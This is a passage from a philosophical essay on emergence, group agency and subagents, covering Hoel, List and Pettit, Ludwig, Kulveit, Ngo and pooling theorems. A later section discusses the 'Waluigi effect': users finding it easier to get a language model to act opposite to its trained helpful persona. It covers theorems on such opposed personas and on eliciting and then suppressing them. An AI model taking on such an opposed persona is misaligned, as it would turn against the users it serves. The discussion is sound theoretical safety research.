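Hoel compares the 0.81 in the upper row with the 1 in the lower row. The lower-level figure in the second experiment is 1 bit because the next position has an entropy of 1.79 bits, and knowing the starting place leaves ½ × log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, of uncertainty.

Grouping also does not add capacity. From the parcel's next position, we can learn only whether it started in a van or on the shelf, so no choice of starting frequencies can give more than 1 bit at either level. In general, anyone who can set the detailed state can imitate any experiment on the groups, and throwing away detail in the results never adds information. Hoel's 2016 paper states that the 1 bit equals the capacity of the channel, and that a system's "causal capacity" can never exceed its channel capacity.

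With a larger fleet of 999 vans and one shelf, effective information falls to about 0.01 bits, but grouping the vans still gives 1 bit. The warehouse worker who decides between a van and the shelf has lost no influence. The first figure is lower because the experimenter almost never tries the shelf.

Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replies that it makes no sense to use the same frequencies at both levels, because the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would then depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". An experimenter who tests a switch tries both positions equally often. This is a good defence of using even frequencies to describe the switch, but it doesn't support the claim about extra causal power, because comparing capacities does not require the same frequencies at both levels. Each level can use the frequencies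 that maximize its own capacity, and the lower level's capacity is still never smaller. Hoel also concedes that nobody has proved effective information to be the uniquely correct measure of causation.

Grouping states that have different effects can also make the group's effect ambiguous. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, compares this to total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we add. Hoel's method gets a definite answer by averaging evenly over all the detailed states in a group. The critique's objection is that the investigator supplies this even mixture, and nothing in the system need correspond to it.

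### Hoel's revisions

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), later published as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), replaces effective information with a score based on two simpler quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause. Combining the entropy-based counterparts of these quantities gives each level a score between 0 and 1. A system shows causal emergence if the score increases at a higher level.

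The new theory starts with the most detailed description, moves to coarser ones, and measures what each level adds to the score, instead of picking one best level as the earlier theory did. Higher levels therefore supplement the lowest level without overriding it. They add nothing if every detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Hoel also reports that gains can appear even when both levels use the frequencies observed in the system, which answers the complaint about uneven experiments.

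But the new score, in its entropy-based form, is the mutual information divided by its largest possible value, log₂ *n* for *n* states, so it doesn't measure the amount of influence. In one of Hoel's examples, a system has two groups of four states. If we suppose that each state leads at random to one of the four in its own group, effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so the old theory found no emergence. The new score rises from ⅓ to 1, because 1 bit is a third of what eight states could carry and all of what two states could carry. Hoel takes this as a case of emergence that the old theory missed. Grouping does increase reliability per distinction, but the system's present state has no more influence on its next state than before.

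*Consilience in Causation* tests whether the result depends on the choice of measure, and finds causal emergence with more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology and statistics. An earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), notes one exception, which Aaronson had pointed to. It is overall effective information calculated from observed frequencies. The 2022 paper replies that this quantity, mutual information, is not traditionally a measure of causation. The range of measures shows that the gain isn't a quirk of one formula. However, they all give higher scores to causes that are sufficient or necessary, so their agreement supports the claim that higher-level causes are often more proportional, not that they add capacity.

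*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) proposes that higher levels convert information from one form to another. This is easier to defend than a claim that requires them to create information. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a high score alone is no longer enough in later methods, and a coarse description must also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy.

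### Better explanation or extra influence

Defenders of higher levels have a strong case about explanation. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) rejects both the view that no level is privileged and the view that only the lowest one matters, because it holds that some levels capture a system's workings better than others. If a customer asks why the parcel came on Tuesday after all, "we always try twice" is a better answer than "Imani went back", because it also tells the customer what to expect next time. Even a complete list of the molecules in Imani's van would be a worse answer than either.

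Someone may also be able to act only at the higher level. A manager who can order second attempts but can't choose the driver can influence the delivery only through the policy. If second attempts always succeed and the parcel never arrives without one, the manager's choice has 1 bit of influence over whether the parcel arrives. Choosing the driver as well would not increase that influence, but it would let the manager influence who rings the doorbell.

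The critics are right that none of this gives the whole any influence beyond what its parts have together. But a whole can still influence something that none of its parts can influence alone, as when both players in Matching Pennies choose by flipping fair coins. The exclusion argument gives no reason to deny this, because it compares the whole with all of its parts together. So a firm may well control outcomes that no employee controls, but only through some combination of what its people and machines do.

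## Whether a whole made of agents is itself an agent

A firm can control outcomes that none of its employees controls. A crowd leaving a stadium can do this too, since it may block a road that no single spectator could block. A firm seems more like an agent than the crowd does because it also appears to have goals and views, and to change its plans when circumstances change. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether those goals and views belong to the firm or only to its members.

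### Three votes

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have views of their own. Much of their argument rests on a voting puzzle called the *discursive dilemma*.

Suppose the delivery company's three directors must decide whether to open a depot in the next town. They agree that the depot will be profitable if and only if the town has enough customers (*p*) and the company can hire enough drivers there (*q*).

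| Director | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majorities contradict one another. A company that acted on all three would advertise to the town's customers, recruit drivers there, and refuse to give them a depot. Holding the votes at different times doesn't help, because if the directors settle *p* in January and *q* in March, they have committed themselves to the depot by May, although two of the three oppose it. A group that has to act consistently must sometimes overrule a majority of its members.

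It can do so in more than one way. If the directors vote only on *p* and *q* and then draw the conclusion, the depot opens. If they vote only on the depot and ignore the reasons, it doesn't, even though their opinions are the same.

If there were one more requirement, the company could even accept a conclusion that every director rejects. Let *r* be the claim that the council will grant planning permission, and suppose that Ada doubts only *p*, Ben only *q*, and Chloe only *r*. Each claim wins by two votes to one, so the company concludes that all three are true, although no director believes this.

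List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement about a claim can't, in general, depend only on what its members think of that claim. Suppose that Ben and Chloe, in the original table, come to reject both *p* and *q*. Ada is still for the depot and the others are still against it, but if the directors vote on *p* and *q*, the depot now loses. To work out the company's view, we need the procedure and each director's views on the whole set of claims. Together these fully explain the company's view, so this argument doesn't show that the company has any influence beyond what its members have together. List's *Group agency and social ontology* accordingly holds both that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and desires to groups and that group agency has individualistic foundations.

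A result that no voter endorses is weak evidence that the group is an agent. If three judges give a skater 5, 5 and 8, the average is 6, a score none of them gave. The company's later behaviour makes it look more like an agent. If wages in the town double, and the directors reconsider *q*, cancel the depot and stop advertising, the company has changed its policy because its actions would have different consequences. It then passes the same causal test as Mr Jones, which his timer failed.

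Some critics object that treating a group as an agent hides how its members vote. Ben thinks the depot is a mistake because the company can't find drivers. If he knows that the directors will vote on *p* and *q*, he can vote against *p* as well, even though he believes it, so that *p* fails and the depot stays closed. Someone who attributed views to the company would then say it doubts there are enough customers, when only Chloe doubts this. We can't understand the decision without knowing why Ben voted as he did. Attributing the doubt to the company may still help us predict what it does next. Having rejected *p*, it will probably not advertise in the town.

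One could also accept the contradiction. If a group thinks whatever most of its members think, the company does hold incompatible views, and groups, unlike individuals, are not rational.

### Group action without group agents

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks we can explain what groups do without treating the groups themselves as agents. His *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) analyses collective action as a single event with several agents. If two people carry a sofa upstairs, there is one event, the sofa's movement, and both people are agents of it. They act together intentionally if each intends that they move the sofa by following a shared plan. Ludwig calls this kind of intention a *we-intention*.

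In a second volume, Ludwig extends the analysis to institutions. His example is the statement that the Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional. As Bratman explains in *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review named after the book, Ludwig takes this to mean that there was such a ruling and that its agents were all the members of the court in 1896 and nobody else. A person is a member under rules that enough people in the society accept.

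The analysis has some odd results. Ludwig proposes that the members of a corporation are its shareholders. "The company delivered the parcel" then describes what the shareholders did and leaves out Imani, who carried the parcel, unless she owns shares. Members must also accept the rules in a way that involves we-intentions. Bratman points out that a judge who works only for the salary may have no such intentions, and so would not be a member of the state on whose behalf she passes sentence. He suggests counting her as a member if she follows the rules for reasons that other people's we-intentions have created. Her salary could be such a reason if others set it up to get judges to do their work.

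Even if this repair succeeds, it doesn't settle whether there are institutional agents. Ludwig's main argument that there are none goes roughly as follows.

1. A person is an agent only because they have a wide web of connected beliefs, desires and intentions. This idea comes from Davidson.
2. The same requirement applies to every agent.
3. Institutions don't have such a web. A committee's mind, Ludwig writes, can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".
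4. Therefore, institutions are not agents.

List and Pettit reject step 3 because they think a group that deals with discursive dilemmas can have enough connected attitudes. Bratman questions step 2, suggesting that people may be just one species of agent and institutions another that doesn't need such connected attitudes. He also notes that successfully reducing something need not eliminate it. The causal theory of action describes what happens in people's minds when they act, but its defenders don't conclude that people never act. Similarly, an account of what the members think and do could explain what it is for an institution to act.

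Bratman's suggestion fits a definition of agency as influence better than Ludwig's argument does. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, though it has no more of a mind than a committee does. Anyone who agrees with them can't use step 2 against companies, but can still accept Ludwig's main point, that a company does nothing unless people do something.

### Kulveit's missing theory

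If wholes and parts can both be agents, we might want a single theory that describes both. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2024, in an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, that no good mathematical theory of this kind exists. He called the subject *hierarchical agency*, and his examples include corporations and their departments, states and their citizens, and bodies and their cells. He counts a collection as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance helps us predict it, and he is interested in systems where this works for both the whole and the parts.

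Kulveit has three requirements for a theory. It should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that if an employee is an agent, the company is an agent too rather than, say, a contract between agents. It should allow different levels to have different beliefs, and one level to have goals about another, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. And it should describe intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, at each level.

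Cartesian frames meet the first requirement, since Ruiz has a frame and so does the pair of officers, but a frame contains no goals. Game theory includes goals but usually puts all the players on one level. Kulveit is more hopeful about *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of belief. In this theory, a hungry animal predicts that it will eat and then acts to make the prediction come true.

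He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and chess players had all learned about conflict but had no common mathematics to express what they knew. He would like a theory that could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people suppress desires that conflict with their plans, while others look for arrangements that all their desires can live with. An AI model might face a similar choice if one part of it tracks what is helpful to the user and another tracks what is harmless.

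A commenter asked whether the key question is simply whether the agents at the top of a hierarchy have the right goals. Kulveit replied that the whole need not be the most powerful agent in the hierarchy. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, but much less than its members. He also argued that mathematics would help specify how an AI system's values should develop. If we train a model to make what it reads "less surprising", the result depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and heavy training may distort that interpretation. A formula for the distance between two probability distributions avoids this problem.

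The commenter remained doubtful, objecting that a single human mind is very poorly modelled as several agents, and that this idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter added that AI systems will have components with different abilities and tendencies, but that these won't be much like agents. Kulveit had already said he expects that both human minds and the first human-level AI can reasonably be modelled as composites. By his own standard, this depends on whether the model improves our predictions. Calling hunger a subagent after someone has eaten predicts nothing. Correctly predicting that two desires will strike a bargain, when a theory of stronger and weaker urges predicts that one of them will win, would be better evidence for the model.

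### Two people with a reason and a pair without one

A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a small model that does use the same kind of object for individuals and groups. An agent makes a decision *d* from a set *D*. The world is in some state *w* from a set *W*, and a known rule gives the probability of each outcome for each *d* and *w*. We can attribute *intent* to a decision *d*\* if there are some beliefs and some utilities *u* that make it the single best decision:

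E[*u* | *d*\*] > E[*u* | *d*] for every other *d* in *D*

The agent's beliefs assign a probability to each state of the world given each decision it could make, so the agent may think the world will respond to its choice. For a group, a decision is a combination of its members' decisions, and everyone outside the group becomes part of the world.

Suppose two people each have a coin, which they can lay down as heads, lay down as tails, or flip. Nothing else is uncertain. Both decide to flip. The first person may have a good reason: she wants the coins to differ, and expects the other person to copy her if she lays her coin down, but not to be able to copy a flip. Laying down heads or tails would then always fail, and flipping would succeed half the time. The second person may have a similar reason.

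The pair has no such reason. It has nothing outside it to be uncertain about, so the value of a decision depends only on how much the pair likes each outcome. If both people flip, each of the four outcomes has probability ¼, so the value of flipping is the average of the outcomes' values. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the pair could do at least as well by laying down its favourite combination. We can therefore attribute intent to each person but not to the pair. If both had laid down heads, we could attribute intent to the pair too.

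The model gives a clear example of agents that fail to form a larger agent. But passing the test is easy, because a decision only has to be the best way to serve some goal. The atmosphere passes when it traps heat, because something that wanted a warm planet would do the same. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

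### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, is also looking for a theory that works at every scale. In his 2025 proposal, *coalitional agency*, agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of smaller subagents in turn. The division stops at subagents with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second.

The standard theory already describes what happens when agents merge. An *expected-utility maximiser* gives each outcome a number and chooses the option with the highest average. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, if several such agents merge into one, its utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Ngo thinks this makes merging too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 cakes, and each values every extra cake equally. If Alice's weight is *w* and she gets *a* cakes, then

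merged utility = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (10 − *a*)

If *w* is more than ½, the merged agent gives Alice all the cakes, and if it is less than ½, it gives them all to Bob. If *w* is exactly ½, every division has a utility of 5, so the merged agent is indifferent between them and a tiny bribe could decide which one it chooses. It can't value a fair division for its own sake. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would be tempted to break the agreement.

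The result is so extreme because the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights give Alice and Bob five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. A commenter pointed out that even in the original example, both might agree in advance to give all the cakes to whoever proves cheaper to supply. Ngo answered that such a deal rewards lying about costs, and that the loser would still want to leave.

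He therefore suggests that agents agree on a decision procedure instead of a merged utility function. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each agent does best by following it honestly. One example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut it and the other choose. For the subagents within a larger agent, Ngo suggests three kinds of procedure.

- *Prediction markets* would combine beliefs. Subagents buy shares in claims that they think are priced too low and sell shares in claims priced too high. They can specialise, so one that knows about traffic can trade only on traffic.
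- *Auctions* would select actions. A plan usually has to control many things at once, and a driver's hands and feet can't follow different plans. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. One that expects a reward of 6 would lose by bidding 7, so it has no reason to exaggerate.
- *Voting* would combine values, because no later event can prove a value right, as an event can prove a forecast right. Ngo is drawn to a system that picks one ballot at random. Two subagents that face an even chance of losing everything may both prefer to vote for a compromise, although they also have a reason to open the bargaining with extreme demands.

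A procedure for settling disagreements need not have beliefs or goals of its own, so it isn't obvious that such a coalition is an agent. Ngo answers that market prices could serve as the coalition's beliefs and the results of votes as its goals. He conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something similar, but describes the work so far as vague and tentative.

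Critics doubt that such coalitions are stable. One points to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that each do a specialised job. They work together so closely that people mistake the colony for a jellyfish, and we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a single animal. The critic expects that the pressures that shaped the colony would also turn most subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose. Subagents that bargain might also choose a leader at random, and the whole would then maximise the leader's utility. Some useful agents have no subagents at all, such as a simple chess program that searches for good moves and scores positions by a fixed rule.

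Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is a very bad deal for the subagents. The square-root example supports him. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for all 10 cakes, each has an average utility of ½ × √10, or about 1.6, but if they take five each, they both get √5, or about 2.2. If every cake is equally valuable, they lose nothing on average by choosing a leader, since each can expect a utility of 5 either way. So the stability of a coalition seems to depend on how much its members gain from compromise. Ngo admits that coalitions are unstable in one way, as democracies are when they fall to dictators, but thinks they tend to outlast the alternatives. He also accepts that the difference between a coalition and a single maximiser would disappear if the agent could plan perfectly.

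### Pooling preferences

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove theorems for part of this programme in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Following active inference, they represent an agent as a probability distribution *P* over outcomes. The agent favours the outcomes it makes likely, and the utility of an outcome *o* is log *P*(*o*).

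We can combine several agents *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on by giving each a weight β and *pooling* their distributions. The weights add up to 1.

linear pool: *P*(*o*) = Σ β*ᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*o*)

logarithmic pool: *P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Π *Pᵢ*(*o*)^β*ᵢ*

The linear pool averages the probabilities, which is the same as picking one agent at random and letting it decide. The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its agent's weight and multiplies the results, and *Z* scales the products so that they add up to 1. An outcome that any member considers nearly impossible therefore becomes unlikely for the whole. The logarithmic pool also suits neural networks. Many of them end by adding up scores for each possible output and converting the totals into probabilities, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

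A member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can make every member strictly better off, but that a logarithmic pool can if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose we apply their construction to Alice and Bob's choice of dinner. They have equal weights and both strongly favour pasta. Alice's second choice is curry, which Bob can't stand, and Bob's is fish, which Alice can't stand.

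| | Alice | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Curry | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Fish | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.1% |

For curry, the logarithmic pool multiplies the square roots of 0.1 and 0.001, which gives 0.01. Dividing by *Z*, which is 0.919, gives 1.1 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, Alice's average utility is −0.48 on her own, −0.81 under the linear pool, and −0.29 under the logarithmic pool. Bob's figures are the same. Both gain from the logarithmic pool because it shifts most of the probability of their second choices to pasta, their shared favourite. That benefit outweighs the small rise, from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, in the chance that each of them gets the dish they can't stand.

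The proof that linear pooling always fails uses a formula for what a member gains:

gain = *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

*H* is entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pool is from the member's own distribution, and is never negative. The average of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose.

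With only two outcomes, even a logarithmic pool can't help everyone. If member *i* gives pasta a probability of *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, then

gain = (*x* − *xᵢ*) × log(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*))

A member who prefers pasta gains only if the pool makes pasta more likely than they did. But the pool's probability always falls between those of the two members. If Alice gives pasta 60 per cent and Bob gives it 90, the pool gives it 79, so Alice gains and Bob loses. If one member prefers pasta and the other prefers curry, both lose.

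### What a gain from pooling means

These theorems compare the pool with a member that acts alone by drawing an outcome at random from its own distribution. If Alice could choose pasta every time, her average utility would be log₂ 0.899, or −0.15, which is better than the −0.29 she gets from the pool. So the logarithmic pool helps Alice and Bob by making them more decisive, but no pool can help an agent that already chooses its favourite outcome every time.

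The theory of pooling also leaves out what the agents are able to do. People often join groups because they can do things together that they can't do alone. For example, Ruiz and Novak can launch a missile only if both turn their keys. In the theory, membership changes how likely the outcomes are but gives nobody new options.

The theory meets Kulveit's requirement of using the same kind of object at every level, because a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. Replacing a member with several subagents that pool to the same distribution also leaves the whole unchanged. But Lee and colleagues prove that a member can benefit from a pool while one of its own subagents loses. Their example is a person whose goals fit a group's, but whose desire for sleep conflicts with the group's wish to be productive. They also prove that for some collections of agents, no choice of weights benefits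 every member. This resembles Bennett's over-constrained systems, in which no policy suits all the parts.

Finding subagents, on the other hand, is too easy. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, so we could divide a loaded die into five subagents or five thousand. Being able to divide a distribution this way is therefore no evidence that the system contains those parts. A distribution also doesn't distinguish what an agent wants from what it expects.

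### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, named after a villain in Nintendo's video games. After developers train a language model to have a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to get it to behave in the opposite way. The theory treats the model as a pool of personas, including a benevolent one called Luigi and possibly an opposed one called Waluigi.

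If the weights change slightly, the change in the model's distribution is approximately

log(*P*′(*o*) / *P*(*o*)) ≈ Σ Δβ*ᵢ* × *vᵢ*(*o*)

Here Δβ*ᵢ* is the change in a persona's weight, and *vᵢ*(*o*) is how much that persona favours *o* compared with its average over the model's outcomes. If we give Luigi more weight but require the model's overall behaviour to stay almost the same, something has to cancel Luigi's influence. For example, suppose Waluigi is Luigi's exact opposite, all other personas are neutral between them, and each unit of weight moves the model by one unit. Then raising Luigi's weight by 0.10 while limiting the total change to 0.02 requires raising Waluigi's by about 0.08. The neutral personas lose a combined 0.18.

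The cancelling could come from another persona that resembles Luigi losing weight, rather than from Waluigi gaining it. Lee and colleagues try to rule this out with a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight. But the cancelling can't happen in that case, because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no persona besides Waluigi loses any, Waluigi must lose some. This leaves only the general result that either an opposed persona gains weight or a similar one loses it.

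The theorem's result also depends largely on the requirement that behaviour stay almost the same. If we add hot water to a bath and want to keep its temperature constant, we must add cold water too. Developers who train a model to be more helpful usually want its behaviour to change somewhat, and the more it may change, the less strengthening of Waluigi the theorem requires.

In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that developers can reduce the probability of harm more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi, if both methods may change the model by the same small amount. This works because each persona gives developers a direction in which they can push the model. Bringing out Waluigi adds a direction, which helps if the existing ones don't already include it and if it affects the probability of harm. However, the comparison doesn't account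 for the drawbacks or dangers of bringing out Waluigi in the first place.

Both results are approximations for small changes, and Lee and colleagues proved them but did not run an experiment on a language model. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its personas need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or character inside a real model. To test the explanation, researchers would have to find such components independently, strengthen one while holding the model's behaviour nearly constant, and see whether an opposed component grows.

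## Whether a part has agency of its own

Imani's dispatcher gave her the goal of making the parcels in her truck arrive by Tuesday, after receiving a more general goal from the company. Because she didn't choose this goal, someone might conclude that she has no agency in her work and only carries out the company's wishes, just as the truck's brakes only do what engineers designed them to do.

1. An agent has at least one goal of its own.
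2. All of a subordinate part's goals come from above.
3. A goal that comes from above is not the part's own.
4. Therefore, a subordinate part is not an agent.

In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) applies similar reasoning to robots. On this view, programming gives a robot only "a kind of pseudo-agency", because the designer imposes the goal and the robot doesn't generate it.

### Where a goal comes from

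The second premise is true of the brakes, whose only goal came from engineers, but not of Imani, who already had goals when she took the job, such as paying the rent and getting home before her daughter's bedtime. She agreed to deliver parcels because it served those goals. A sceptic could reply that delivering parcels still isn't her own goal, so she may be an agent at home but isn't one at work. That reply depends on the third premise.

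Nobody meets the condition in the third premise, because nobody chooses their first desires. People like sweet food because of evolution, and many care about good manners because their parents did. If we later choose to want something, we choose it based on desires we already have, which trace back to ones we didn't choose. So if a goal must start with us to be our own, nobody has any goals of their own, and by the first premise nobody is an agent.

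Parents deliberately give their children goals, and those goals can still be the children's own. Suppose two women love chess. One found a chess set in the attic as a child, and the other found one that her father had left out in the hope that she would take up the game. Both are equally agents when they sit down to play, even though only the second woman's love of chess was somebody's plan. This example counts against a sceptic who might answer that evolution isn't "above" anyone, and that only goals somebody deliberately gave us fail to be our own.

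*Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes a different standard of ownership, from biology, under which a system's goals are its own if pursuing them helps to keep it alive. A heart cell meets this standard, because the body that feeds it would die if the heart stopped pumping, but a truck's brakes do not, because braking does nothing to maintain them. The standard gives a reason to treat parts of animals differently from parts of trucks but, like other accounts based on survival, it fits badly with goals such as winning at chess.

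I think the argument goes wrong in the phrase "a goal of its own". If it means a goal the agent pursues, the first premise is reasonable but the third is false, since Imani can pursue a goal that came from the dispatcher. If it means a goal the agent originated, the third premise is true but the first would exclude all of us.

We can avoid the phrase by asking separately where a goal came from, who can change it, and whether its holder pursues it flexibly.

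| Goal | Where it came from | Who can change it | Flexible pursuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes' goal of keeping the wheels from locking | Engineers | Engineers | No, only by a fixed rule |
| A chess program's goal of winning | Programmers | Programmers | Yes |
| Imani's goal of finishing the route | The dispatcher | The dispatcher, or Imani if she refuses | Yes |
| Imani's wish for people to like her | Evolution and upbringing | Nobody at will, though it may fade | Yes |

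People can act on a desire they can't change, as in the last row, and the chess program can pursue an imposed goal with great skill. So we can't predict how flexibly something will pursue a goal by knowing the goal's origin or whether its holder can change it.

### Entities and systems

Chin and colleagues distinguish between an *entity*, which sets goals, and a *system*, which achieves them, but the same thing can be both. In their example of the Apollo programme, the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon, and up to 400,000 people worked to achieve it, including parts of the government that had set it. A teacher sets goals for a class but is also part of the system for achieving them, because the results depend on the teacher's beliefs and character.

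For a delivery company, drivers and trucks are part of a system for delivering parcels. But a driver also sets smaller goals, such as reaching the motorway before rush hour, and uses the truck and a journey plan to achieve them. Chin and colleagues call the driver a *sub-entity* of the company. The truck's brakes belong to a system but set no goals. The driver didn't set the brakes' goal either, and can only use the brakes, check them, and report faults.

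This answers part of the sceptical argument, because the driver can be an entity while belonging to somebody else's system. It is less clear what counts as setting a goal. In a truck with adaptive cruise control, the outer loop sets a target speed for the inner loop. If that counts, the outer loop is an entity, and a truck contains many entities. Chin and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they deny that a thermostat sets goals. They also leave open how goal-directed an AI system must be to count as an entity.

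One way to judge whether a part has agency of its own is to ask whether it can change its goal. The cruise control calculates its target speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and it can't choose to ignore that distance. Imani can give up on the motorway, swap routes with Tom, or go home.

### Attributes of wholes

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to ask whether a part of a person wants or decides anything. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), the neuroscientist M. R. Bennett (not the Bennett of Stack Theory) and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker define the *mereological fallacy* as ascribing to a part something that makes sense only for the whole. The name comes from mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that a person thinks and decides but the person's brain doesn't, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't. Smit and Hacker, in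 *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that the fallacy is strictly a misuse of words and not an invalid argument, although it leads to invalid arguments.

Their reason is that words like "believe" get their meaning from what people and animals do. If a small child sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, we can say she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can go to the sofa or look puzzled if the cat has gone.

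The objection doesn't apply to drivers. Imani is part of the company, but she can look under a sofa as well as anyone. So a brain region can't have beliefs because it can't behave in the relevant ways, not because it is a part. Bennett and Hacker also accept that some words for sensations apply to parts, since a person's leg can hurt.

The objection therefore depends on what agency requires. It counts against brain regions and brakes if agency requires beliefs. But if agency requires only steering towards an outcome, some parts of the body seem to do that. Ball describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s, in which a human immune cell crawls among red blood cells after a bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the cell follows until it catches and swallows it. The cell seems to be chasing the bacterium, even if it has no beliefs.

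The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a requirement for action that would exclude the immune cell. According to Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, Burge holds that an action must involve the whole organism and come from its "central behavioral capacities", not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it swims. A person who shivers or sneezes is behaving but not acting, and some simple reflexes are not even the person's behaviour, because they belong to a subsystem. On this account, the driver acts by steering, but the brakes do not act, because they are a subsystem of something that isn't an organism.

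Pollon objects that Burge doesn't explain what "central behavioral capacities" are, particularly in a creature with only one cell. On the most straightforward biological interpretations, all behaviour counts as action, including sneezing. If we adjust the phrase to fit Burge's examples, it relies on mental representations, which Burge wanted to avoid. One could defend Burge by saying that the examples come first and science will fill in the details later. Pollon replies that the account would then be compatible with whatever science found, which would make it trivial.

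Burge thinks agency probably extends to amoebae, so an amoeba that hunts a bacterium is acting. An immune cell that does much the same thing inside a person is not acting, because it belongs to a larger organism. We need a reason why living inside a body matters here. If the reason is that the cell hunts for the body's benefit, this repeats the argument from assigned goals.

### Control from inside

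Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea offer another reason, which is that something outside the cell directs it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they define agency as control of the self by the self. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore, one carried by a current and the other swimming away from noisy children. Only the second is acting as an agent in leaving the shore, because her own wish for quiet directs her.

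On this view, the more a system's direction comes from outside, the less agency it has. Babcock and McShea accept that a bacterium wandering where there is no food therefore has more agency than one following a trail of food, even though the first will starve. They also accept that a person beyond the reach of any law has more agency than a citizen.

By this standard, the dispatcher's instructions reduce Imani's agency but leave her plenty. Babcock and McShea make a similar point about dung beetles, which use polarised light in the sky to walk away from a dung pile. The light determines the beetle's overall path, but the beetle controls the details of its movement.

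The result changes if we draw the boundary around the whole company. The dispatcher's instructions then come from inside it, so they contribute to the company's agency even though they reduce Imani's. Babcock and McShea suggest that some insect colonies may be the agent for many behaviours, with a single ant mainly a part of the colony.

Under their theory, a part can have agency of its own, because anything in which larger structures direct smaller ones has some agency. Even a hurricane does, since its rotating winds direct its eye. The brake system would presumably have a little too, because its controller directs the brake pressure.

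I think the theory's weakness is that it treats information and instructions alike. For Babcock and McShea, one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. On their theory, a traffic report therefore controls a driver who pays attention to it and reduces the driver's agency. But a driver who hears the report is more likely to arrive on time, and so has more control over the outcome. An instruction to drive to a different town, by contrast, changes which outcome the driver is trying to bring about. The bacterium's trail of food is more like the traffic report.

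### Little men and competing cells

Dennett approaches the problem from the opposite direction, by asking how a mind could consist of parts at all. If we explain seeing and deciding by a *homunculus*, or little man, inside the head, we still have to explain how he sees and decides, and we seem to need another little man inside him.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) recalls the solution he defended in *Brainstorms* (1978). We replace the little man with a committee of less clever ones, each with a narrower task. We then replace each member with a committee of still less clever ones, and so on until the members only have to do something like pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. For example, we could divide a dispatcher's work into grouping parcels by district, putting each driver's stops in order, and comparing the lengths of two routes.

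By 2008 Dennett thought the committee was too orderly a model for the brain. It suits a computer, where every circuit gets electricity regardless of how well it works. Neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and the successful ones gain influence over the networks they belong to. Dennett calls most of the body's other cells "willing slaves", but describes neurons as competent agents in a struggle for life. This suggests that Imani also differs from the brakes in having something to gain or lose, such as her job.

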